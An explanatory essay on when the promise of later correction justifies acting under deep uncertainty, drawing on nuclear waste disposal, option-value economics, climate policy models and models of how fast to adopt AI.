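# Act now, correct later: when the promise of later correction justifies acting under deep uncertainty

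## What is the argument for acting now and correcting later?

People who propose a step with uncertain effects often defend it by promising that somebody will monitor them and, if the step does harm, stop it and repair the damage. According to the act-and-correct argument, this promise justifies acting now, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Officials use the argument when they license a medicine or build a dam, and private individuals use it too, usually without noticing.

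A shopper who cannot decide about a coat buys it because the shop will exchange it within two weeks. Leiden University's description of a research project on such decisions uses shops like this as an example of what people prefer. The argument for acting now and correcting later is about as strong here as it ever gets, because if the coat pinches, the wearer will feel it within a few days and the shop will refund the full price. Even so, people often do not revise their first choice when they can, according to *Having second thoughts*, a doctoral thesis on this kind of decision.

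The burial of nuclear waste is a public example. The most radioactive waste from power stations stays dangerous for between about 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle, and specialists generally agree that the best place for it is deep underground. Nobody can reliably predict how the rock and containers will behave over that time, or what people living near the site will do. Planners have therefore promised that later decision-makers will be able to change course during the project and get the waste back out. According to Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, these promises are meant to leave room for a remedy if the site performs worse than expected, keep options open for later generations, and make the public more willing to accept a site. The last purpose deserves some suspicion, because a promise of correction can win consent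 even if nobody keeps it.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. If the step does harm, the harm will show itself in time.
2. Someone will recognise it for what it is.
3. Those in charge will respond.
4. Their response will remove most of the harm.
5. Acting now on these terms beats waiting, and it beats a smaller trial.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a radioactive waste site leaks. The leak may not reach the nearest well for three thousand years, too late for any remedy. Or it may reach the well within a decade, but doctors blame the resulting illnesses on a local factory. The regulator might trace the illnesses to the leak but do nothing because the country has nowhere else to put the waste. Or the regulator might order the waste removed, but the groundwater stays contaminated. Finally, crews may find and seal the leak within a season,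 with no lasting damage, but the country didn't need to open the site yet because surface storage would have served for another fifty years.

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, arrives at similar terms by way of medical ethics. The paper treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, takes the codes that govern experiments on human beings, such as the Nuremberg Code, and adapts them into sixteen conditions. Experimenters should monitor the risks. They should have the "possibility and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment", scale up gradually, and make sure that harm is reversible or, where that is impossible, that the victims get compensation. They should also first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, which bears on the fifth premise.

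These conditions set out what experimenters should secure, whereas the premises predict what will happen. A ministry can have a monitoring plan and the legal power to halt the project even if those predictions are false. Compensation may make an experiment fairer, but it does not make the fourth premise true, because paying an injured person does not undo the injury.

The premises can fail separately, but they are linked. David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, described the best-known link in 1980. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates his dilemma, people know too little to control a technology well in its early years, and by the time they know enough, groups with an interest in keeping it in use stand in the way.

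The third premise can also fail when decision-makers have good measurements. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a society in which every action brings an immediate benefit, while the accumulated stock of past actions raises the risk of catastrophe once it passes an unknown tipping point. The decision-makers can observe the stock, but they hold biased beliefs that reduce welfare. The model assumes this bias, so it is not evidence of how common such bias is.

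Three terms help in judging a promise of later correction. The correction lag is the time from the start of a harm until a corrective step takes effect, including the months or years when nobody can see the harm and the time people spend arguing about its cause. The residual loss is the harm that remains after a successful correction. For the coat, the lag is a few days and the residual loss is a bus fare. Correctability is the chance that people will notice, stop and repair a harmful action, together with the share of the harm that the repair removes. It is easy to overrate because every premise must hold, and most people would consider a nine-in-ten chance safe for each one. As an invented example, suppose a harm has a nine-in-ten chance of showing in time, and recognition, response and effective repair each have a nine-in-ten chance if the earlier steps have succeeded. All four steps would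 then succeed only about 66 times in 100.

Correctability also costs money. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects to Collingridge's preference for easily corrected decisions because ease of correction brings high control costs, which depend on the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error when it occurs, and the time that correction takes. A waste site from which engineers can still retrieve the waste presumably needs staff and upkeep for as long as it stays open. Such costs belong in the fifth premise's comparison, and a proposal that omits them understates the cost of acting.

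### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A gambler at a roulette table faces ordinary risk. On a wheel with 37 slots, a bet on a single number wins once in 37 spins on average and pays 35 times the stake, so the gambler loses about 2.7 per cent of each stake in the long run. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses roulette to show that decision theory normally starts with a table of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the result of each combination. The gambler then assigns probabilities to the states and values to the results. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest average value.

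Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. Two people may give different answers, and neither can show the other to be wrong. The definition on the page for RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Helgeson's definition is wider still and includes uncertainty about which actions will be available, now and in future. This complicates the argument for acting now and correcting later, because the correction is itself a future action, and the parties may not know whether anyone will be able to take it.

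Under ordinary risk, an analyst can include later correction in the calculation like any other possibility, with a probability and a cost, and work out whether to act. Under deep uncertainty, there are no agreed numbers to put in. The argument for acting is then that nobody has to know what will go wrong, provided that somebody will fix it. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, describes a related distinction between control that relies on anticipation and control that people exercise after something has entered society.

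But "somebody will fix it" is also a forecast. Relying on it instead of a forecast of the harm is an improvement only where people know more about their power to correct the harm than about the harm itself. A shopper who is unsure about a coat but knows the shop will exchange it is in that position. The planner of a waste site can't say how the rock will behave three thousand years from now and has no better idea who will be there to respond.

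### Withdrawing a decision and undoing its effects

A regulator might license a drug and learn two years later that it destroys some patients' hearing. The regulator can withdraw the licence in a day, but those patients will stay deaf.

A decision is revocable if someone can withdraw it, whether or not anyone can undo its effects. Effects are reversible if they can return to their earlier state, or close to it, at a stated cost and in a stated time. In the drug case, the decision was revocable but the injury was irreversible. The withdrawal was still worthwhile because it spared everyone who would have taken the drug next, though it did nothing for those already harmed. A defender of the licence who said "we can always withdraw it" would have been right about the decision, but this would not have shown that the injury could be reversed.

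Bergen makes the same distinction for nuclear technologies. In that thesis, they count as reversible only if society can stop developing and using them and can also undo their undesirable outcomes. *Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test* applies both requirements to burying nuclear waste and concludes that it does not count as reversible. One reason is that a country would find it hard to stop developing the technology once it had begun, so this public decision would be hard to withdraw even before anyone tried to dig up the waste.

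The definition of "reversible" needs to include cost and time because the word is nearly useless without them. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. In that sense, a spilt drink and an extinct species are both irreversible. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where a case falls depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost.

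Effects can fade on their own or be actively reversed, and anyone who promises later correction should specify which they are relying on. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives the example of campaigners who draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it. They cannot unsend their letters, but the attention may fade as other business crowds it out, and some of it would have come anyway. The campaigners can also try to undo the effect, for instance by explaining to the people they persuaded why they have changed their minds. MichaelA expects fading to remove more of the effect than active reversal does, having found few convincing examples of active reversal. That is a guess about advocacy, and it does not apply everywhere, since radioactive waste can take up to 200,000 years to fade.

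Even scientists who rely on the word "irreversible" often don't define it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 articles that substantively use "reversible" or "irreversible" and found a definition in only about a quarter of them. They also quote the current glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which counts a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. Under that definition, the loss of a glacier that would take a thousand years to regrow is irreversible on the time scale that matters to the farmers below it, but reversible on a geologist's. The definition also considers only natural recovery, so an effect that engineers could undo next year might still count as irreversible.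 Anyone who calls a step reversible therefore needs to say how soon it could be reversed, and who or what would reverse it.

### Two arguments that resemble it

The case for keeping options open starts from the same ignorance but often leads to the opposite advice. One version, which MichaelA reports hearing fairly often, is that if an action is irreversible and we can still take it later, we should hold off even if it looks good today. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of being able to use later information before taking an irreversible step. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turns the idea into a rule for regulators. When they lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

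People who make either argument value the ability to respond later. Someone who uses the act-and-correct argument concludes that it is safe to go ahead because people can repair the effects of acting, while someone who wants to keep options open usually fears that they can't and so thinks it is better to wait.

The two are easy to confuse because one feature can serve in both. Keeping buried waste retrievable leaves options open for later generations, and planners also cite this as a reason to bury the waste now. Whether burial keeps options open depends on the alternative. A retrievable site leaves more choices than one sealed for good, but quite possibly fewer than a store on the surface. The wish to keep options open also doesn't always favour delay. A regulator's "option" may cost money today, and a campaign that waits may miss the one moment when a law could be changed.

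The second, cruder argument is that we should act because any choice is a gamble. It draws on a serious criticism of precaution. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, asks whether the precautionary principle, which in its weaker forms holds that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no ground for refusing to regulate, offers any helpful guidance. But if every choice is a gamble, so is waiting, and the argument gives no reason to prefer acting. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* adds that the gambles are seldom equal. Its example is offshore oil drilling, some of which a country could avoid by saving energy. It sees catastrophic risk on the side of drilling and "no appreciable risk on the other". That is probably too strong, since energy-saving measures have drawbacks of their own, but the stakes are still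 unequal.

The crude argument includes no promise of correction, so people could use it to defend a step that nobody could ever repair. Asking "and if it goes wrong?" usually distinguishes it from the act-and-correct argument, because a person making the latter must have an answer.

### Why the argument appeals

The downsides of waiting are easy to overlook. The benefits of a good step shrink with every year of delay, and some opportunities do not come back. MichaelA points out that delay can beat acting only if the decision-maker will later know more, or if the step will become more favourable. Where neither is likely, delay leaves the decision-maker with the same choice, the same information and less time.

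Some knowledge comes only from practice. Laboratory tests and field trials leave out long-term cumulative effects, and they often differ from the way people will really use a technology. They also cannot test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Van de Poel argues that introducing a technology into society often reduces these uncertainties, and that trying to foresee everything can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots that consume all the matter on the planet, and away from the duller problems that a new technology is more likely to cause. The philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom recommended small steps and learning from error for related reasons. Adaptive management, which means running a natural system through planned cycles of action, monitoring and adjustment, is a similar approach.

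Refusing every uncertain step is also risky. Aaron Wildavsky, whose work on technical risk van de Poel draws on, argued that trying to anticipate and prevent dangers often weakens the ability to cope with unexpected ones. A society that never allowed small failures would have little practice at correcting problems.

There is reason to distrust the comfort of thinking "we can always change it," which is part of the appeal of acting now. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of the experimental research, reports that people are less satisfied with reversible choices than with final ones, and regret them more. This is despite a general expectation that being able to reverse a decision will lead to better decisions. The evidence is limited, because regret is a poor measure of whether a choice was right, and personal choices are very different from licensing a drug.

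The good reasons on this list mostly support doing something before everything is known, but the act-and-correct argument is for taking the full step at once. A pilot, a version of the step with less upside that is less risky or easier to reverse, avoids some of the harm from waiting and provides some of the knowledge that only practice can give. To justify the full step, its defenders have to show what a pilot would miss, such as effects that appear only at scale, or what the country would lose during the pilot.

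## When does the chance to learn favour waiting?

A defender of acting now has to show that it is better than waiting, and the main benefit of waiting is knowledge. Learning by waiting means gaining information that arrives with time or research whether or not anyone acts. For example, chemists who test a marsh plant for medical uses will get the same result whether or not a developer has drained the marsh, but if the marsh is already gone, the result comes too late to save it. The case for waiting is weaker when only acting produces the information, as when a company drills to find out whether a seabed holds oil.

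### The two-period model

Cost-benefit analysts commonly replace an uncertain benefit with its average and pick the option with the higher total. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Claude Henry (*Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, 1974) showed that this method overvalues irreversible projects when better information is on its way.

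Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the model in a simple form. A planner has two periods in which to develop a tract of wild land. The planner knows what development will bring in the first period, but learns only between the periods whether it will bring a gain or a loss in the second. Land developed in the first period stays developed, while land left wild can still be developed in the second. Every acre brings the same benefit, so the best choice is always to develop all of the tract or none of it.

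A planner can respond to the news only if the land is still undeveloped. The quasi-option value is how much more preserving the land is worth to a planner who expects the news than to one who expects none. Fisher and Hanemann compare it to a tax, because taxing development by that amount would lead planners who ignore the coming news to choose correctly.

### A wetland that might be restored

Suppose developing a wetland is worth 100. Preserving it will be worth either 0 or 180, with equal chances, and a survey next year will determine which. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a planner who had to make a permanent choice today would develop the wetland.

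The planner could instead pay 5 to wait for the survey results. If the wetland turns out to be worthless, the planner develops it and gets 100. If it turns out to be worth 180, the planner keeps it. The average is 140, or 135 after the cost of waiting, which is 35 more than the planner would get by developing at once.

The even chances in this example are invented, and under deep uncertainty the parties could not agree on them, but they may not need to. If *p* is the chance that the wetland proves to be worth 180, waiting is worth 95 + 80*p*, which makes it the best of the three choices whenever *p* is between about 6 and 95 per cent. A developer who puts the chance at 10 per cent and a conservationist who puts it at 90 per cent should therefore both want the survey. They would still have to agree on the payoffs and on whether the survey will settle the question, and in a real dispute they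 might not.

Now suppose the development can be undone. Under the act-and-correct argument, the planner should develop today and restore the wetland if the survey shows it was valuable. Restoring it means giving up the development's 100 in return for a wetland worth *R*.

| Plan | Value at even chances | Value if the chance of 180 is *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Develop for good | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve for good | 90 | 180*p* |
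| Wait for the survey, then choose | 135 | 95 + 80*p* |
| Develop now, restore if valuable | 50 + *R*/2 | 100(1 − *p*) + *Rp* |

At even chances, acting first beats waiting only if *R* is more than 170. The restored wetland's shortfall from the original 180, plus the bill for earthworks and replanting, must therefore total less than 10. If the developer could keep some income from the first year, the threshold for *R* would fall by that amount.

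In general, acting first is better when the residual loss is smaller than the loss from waiting divided by the probability that correction will be needed. Here that limit is 5 divided by one half, or 10. If the loss from waiting were 30 instead of 5, the limit would rise to 60. Acting first therefore looks best where delay does more harm or correction is seldom needed.

Two people who both prefer a survey to permanent development can disagree again once someone promises restoration, because the rule depends on the probability each assigns. The developer, at one chance in ten, would act first if the restored wetland were worth more than 130, while the conservationist, at nine in ten, would require more than 174.

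### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about learning before choosing in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Take an agent who has precise probabilities, revises them by Bayes's rule and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Free information cannot lower that agent's expected utility. If *a* is an act, *u* its utility and *Y* the evidence, then

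E[ max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | *Y*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*)).

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing at once. The proof is short. Whatever the agent would have done without the evidence, the agent can still do after seeing it, so looking can only add to the possibilities. Looking is strictly better if at least one possible result would change the choice. (With imprecise probabilities, the guarantee can fail.)

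The requirement that information be free is hard to meet. If an opportunity closes while the agent is looking, the information isn't free, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is worth getting. Some information also has no value. If the wetland could be worth at most 80, the planner would develop it whatever the survey found, so paying 5 for the survey would be a waste. People who propose to wait should therefore be able to name a finding that would change the decision.

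### Two kinds of option value

Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar idea from finance. Most investment spending is hard to recover and can be put off, according to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm that could build a factory therefore holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that it need not use. Building the factory uses up that option, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that the firm should count this loss as part of the factory's cost.

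*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value measure different things, although people often treat them as the same. The quasi-option value is what new information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is how much someone gains from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never.

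In the wetland example, waiting and using the survey is worth 135. Waiting a year without a survey and then developing is worth 95, and never developing is worth 90. The quasi-option value is 135 − 95, or 40. Traeger calls the difference between 95 and 90 the simple option value, because it comes from being able to develop later even without new information. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 135 minus the value of the best now-or-never choice, 100, or 35.

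Either concept gives the right advice if people use it correctly. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, a positive number means wait. With the quasi-option value, the planner should act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value,

where the net present value is the advantage of acting now over never acting. For the wetland this is 10 against 45, so the planner waits.

Leaving out the simple option value can reverse the advice. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Starting it in the second period instead multiplies its value by a fraction β. The quasi-option value is β/2, because an investor who waits learns the payoff first and avoids paying 1 for nothing half the time. That is always less than 1, so an investor who looked only at the quasi-option value would never wait. But the simple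 option value is β, and the two together exceed 1 when β is above two thirds, so waiting is then better. Below two thirds, the investor should start at once, even though the project is irreversible and waiting would reveal its payoff.

Few people have measured these values, so it is uncertain how much they matter in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a far larger effect in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. However,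 there were only 158 respondents, and the payment was hypothetical.

### When better information favours the irreversible step

In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". An irreversible step can therefore still be justified. If keeping the wetland decision open cost 45 instead of 5, waiting would be worth 95 and the planner should develop.

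A less obvious exception arises when people can choose how far to go, as when a planner could pave a tenth of the land or a family could spend a third of its savings. The prospect of better information seems to favour a smaller irreversible step today, and Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found the condition under which it does.

In Epstein's model, the decision-maker chooses the size of a first step, *x*₁, then receives some evidence, and then chooses a second step, *x*₂. The first step may limit the second, so *x*₂ has to come from a set *C*(*x*₁). Let π stand for the decision-maker's beliefs after the evidence, with πᵢ the probability of state *z*ᵢ. The best result still available is

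*J*(*x*₁, π) = max over *x*₂ in *C*(*x*₁) of Σᵢ πᵢ *U*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*ᵢ).

The effect of better information on the best first step depends on how ∂*J*/∂*x*₁, the value of making that step slightly bigger, changes with beliefs, π. Epstein evaluates this derivative at the first step that is best under the better information. If the derivative is concave in π, the prospect of better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged. If it is convex, the best first step is larger or unchanged. If it is neither, the effect depends on the particular evidence.

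Better evidence spreads beliefs out. A good survey leaves the planner nearly certain one way or the other, while a poor one leaves the planner close to the starting odds. Because the value of a slightly bigger first step is a concave function of these beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average value, so the planner takes a smaller first step.

Epstein applies this to a planner who can turn farmland into highway but cannot turn it back. Let *x*₁ be the farmland left intact. An extra acre is worth something in the second period only if the planner then wants more farmland than is left. Otherwise the planner paves the acre, and having kept it adds nothing. The value of keeping it is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function of beliefs, which makes it convex in beliefs. So the planner keeps more farmland when more information is coming, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect.

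In saving decisions, the prospect of learning can favour the irreversible act, which is spending. Money spent today cannot be spent tomorrow, so consumption is irreversible in much the same way as paving. If a person will soon learn more about the return on later investments, carrying more wealth forward would let them make better use of that information. But the information also makes their future better on average, which gives them less reason to save for it. For a standard family of utility functions, Epstein shows that the result depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes proportional gambles with their wealth. The prospect of better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, increases spending if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

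Values above 1 are common in economic models, so this case matters. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the usual presumption in favour of caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, this unwillingness is the same thing as high risk aversion.

### The two irreversibilities of climate policy

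A government that delays cutting emissions adds to warming that will last. One that cuts them now may be unable to recover the money it spends on wind farms and carbon-capture plants if warming turns out to be mild. Charles Kolstad, in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), and Alistair and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), studied how the prospect of learning affects this choice. The risk of unrecoverable investment is a reason to cut less until more is known, while the lasting warming is a reason to cut more.

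Kolstad found that lasting emissions strengthen the case for early cuts in these models only if people might later want to take more carbon out of the air than they emit. Otherwise, a society that has emitted too much can correct the mistake by emitting less later. As in the farmland argument, the limit on later choices matters only if it might bind. Ulph and Ulph showed that even a simple model of warming need not satisfy Epstein's condition. They also proved that the prospect of learning does call for lower emissions today if the limit would bind even without learning.

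It no longer seems unlikely that we would want net emissions below zero, though it probably did in the 1990s. In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) calculate a plan that weighs the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Under this plan, the world removes more carbon than it emits for two centuries.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), asked when the prospect of learning justifies more prevention even if no such limit binds. In their model, today's consumption adds to a stock of pollution that may do harm later, and scientists will learn more about the harm in the meantime. Learning allows society to adapt, which makes the future better on average and reduces the need for prevention now. But it also means that future consumption will rise or fall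 depending on what scientists learn, which gives a prudent society a reason to do more prevention now.

For a widely used class of utility functions, the prospect of learning justifies more prevention if and only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′).

Here *u*′, *u*″ and *u*‴ are the first three derivatives of the utility of consumption. Risk aversion measures dislike of risk, and prudence measures how much more someone saves when the future becomes riskier. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, the condition reduces to γ < 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings model. If γ is 2, the prospect of learning is a reason for less prevention today. So using scientific progress to justify early prevention requires a fairly specific claim about preferences, unless an irreversible limit provides a separate reason.

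### How much waiting do climate models recommend?

Theory does not settle whether the chance to learn favours waiting, so economists have estimated its effect with larger models. Gasser and colleagues compare two extreme cases, using 600 equally likely versions of how the Earth responds to emissions. One planner knows at once which version is true and tailors the policy to it, while the other never finds out and has to choose a single policy for all 600. When the goal is to balance the costs of cutting emissions against climate damage, the planner who never learns reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2041, about two decades before the typical date for the planner who knows. When the goal is to limit warming to 2°C, the difference is only three years. In this model, the prospect of learning therefore weakens the case for early cuts, but how much depends heavily on the goal.

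Real learning would fall between these extremes. Gasser and colleagues argue that learning would have to be very fast to change near-term policy much. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025), its estimated range has narrowed little over six reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but how fast scientists learn in future depends on whether they are trying to estimate the long-run or the shorter-run response.

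Friedl and colleagues (2023) found more support for waiting. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, reports that in their model learning roughly halves the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions, if the true climate sensitivity is moderate, but makes almost no difference if it is near the top of the range. The planner in this model resolves most of the uncertainty about sensitivity within about ten years. That looks optimistic given how little the range has narrowed so far, so the halving probably overstates the case for delay.

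*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between acting and waiting. The planner doesn't know how severe the damage from high temperatures will be until an event reveals it, and the event becomes more likely as the planet warms. Median emissions are 10 to 12 per cent lower just after the news than just before it, so the planner does delay some cuts. But the planner also makes substantial cuts from the start and spends heavily on research into clean technology. In the version without any special aversion to uncertainty, research takes between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent of output in most cases just before the news, and between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent afterwards, depending on how bad the news is. Barnett and colleagues present these numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, and their model is too stylised to support a precise target.

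The case for early action is stronger when the economy is slow to change. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2024) adds the cost of building clean industry quickly. With this cost included, a planner who expects to learn late how much carbon the world can still emit invests more at the start, because waiting might leave too much to build in too little time. In terms of the wetland example, a rushed correction costs more, so the residual loss is higher.

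A partial step now may capture much of the benefit of full action. Daniel, Litterman and colleagues estimate in *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* that delaying the best carbon price by ten years costs society about 4 per cent of consumption for each year of delay. Cutting emissions by about 30 per cent during that decade, roughly half the best rate, avoids about two thirds of the loss. Stronger action afterwards cannot recover what people lost during the delay.

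All of these calculations except the wetland comparison rely on probabilities that the parties may not accept. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, avoid assigning probabilities to rival models. They build 100 models from the published literature, find the best policy for each, and test every policy in all 100. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the model that turns out to be true. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that treats every model as equally likely. Nobody in these models learns or changes course, so the figures measure the harm from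 mistakes that are never corrected. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists still disagree about whether it does.

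## When does acting teach more than waiting?

The planner in the wetland example could wait for a survey whose results would arrive whether or not anyone drained the land. In learning by doing, such as drilling for oil, only the action itself produces the information. Where most of the useful knowledge is of this kind, people who delay forgo the benefits of acting and learn little.

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite advice on how fast to adopt a new technology, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn of its harms differ. Both models were prompted by concern about AI, including a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but their mathematics is not specific to AI.

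### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will strike at a random date, and every sector that keeps using the technology after that will suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors will be unable to switch back.

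The date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so society learns just as fast if nobody uses it. Each quiet year makes a flaw less likely. If *μ* is the current probability of a flaw and *λ* is the yearly rate at which a flawed technology produces its disaster, then

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, the probability of a flaw, *μ*, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

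A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, times everything it would then lose. As *μ* falls, the sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption usually speeds up later. In the example, damage is one to five times a sector's output, and each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

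A technology that grows faster should take longer to spread. The damage it does if it turns out to be flawed grows with its capability, so faster growth means more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total.

Some of the delay in this example has little to do with learning. The two technologies start out equally productive, so switching gains nothing at first. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, nobody adopts for about the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, or the first 9 in the faster one, so I would not read 40 or 60 years as an estimate of how long caution should last.

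The assumption that adoption teaches nothing matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. But they accept that early adoption might teach something, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When only adoption reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the reverse assumption. In the model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner believes the technology is harmful with probability *μ* and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor *δ*.

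If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out between the periods with probability *x*, the level of adoption in the first period. Full adoption always reveals the harm, adoption at 30 per cent reveals it 30 per cent of the time, and without adoption the planner learns nothing.

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. A planner who ignores learning adopts if *b* > *μd*, that is, if the chance of harm *μ* is below 0.25.

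Now suppose the planner can drop the technology after the first period. Full adoption brings *b* − *μd* on average in the first period. In the second, the planner drops a harmful technology and gets nothing, or keeps a safe one and gets *b*. The total is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

which is positive if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

With these numbers the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. (Gans's 2024 manuscript prints *d* − *δb* in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus sign.) When the chance of harm is between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner expects a loss in the first period but adopts anyway to learn from the result. At 0.30, the expected loss is 0.2 and the discounted gain in the second period is 0.63.

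A half-measure does worse here than full adoption or none. If the trial is too small, even a good result leaves the planner too worried to continue, so the trial is wasted. Once the trial is large enough for a good result to persuade the planner to continue, each further bit of adoption adds the same amount to the total payoff, so if it is worth going that far, it is worth adopting fully.

Gans calls this case "reversible", but it is only revocable, since dropping the technology does not repair the damage from the first period.

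If the planner cannot withdraw, full adoption is worth (1 + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) whatever the planner learns, because the news arrives when there is nothing left to decide. Partial adoption leaves something to decide. If harm shows, the planner stays at *x*, and if it doesn't, the planner goes on to full adoption. The total is then

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first term is what the planner would get from the same plan without learning anything. The second term is the value of learning. It depends on *x*(1 − *x*) because *x* is the chance of exposing a harmful technology and 1 − *x* is the share of the economy that the planner can still protect. The value of learning is zero if the planner adopts nothing or everything, and largest when *x* is one half.

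Full adoption is best only if *μ* is below *b*/((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), which is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. Above that, the best first step is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / (2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

This gives 69 per cent adoption if the chance of harm is 0.2, and 50 per cent if it is 0.25. Partial adoption remains better than none up to a chance of harm of about 0.29, where the best first step is still 41 per cent. Past that point the planner should stay out altogether. (The manuscript puts the upper limit at what would be 0.33 here, but partial adoption is already worth less than nothing by then.)

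Gans also considers "lab learning", a two-period version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, in which people can discover harm without adopting anything. The same payoffs give these limits on the chance of harm:

| Source of knowledge | Planner can withdraw | Planner cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adopt fully below 0.25 | Adopt fully below 0.25 |
| Adoption itself | Adopt fully below 0.39 | Adopt fully below 0.15, partly up to 0.29 |
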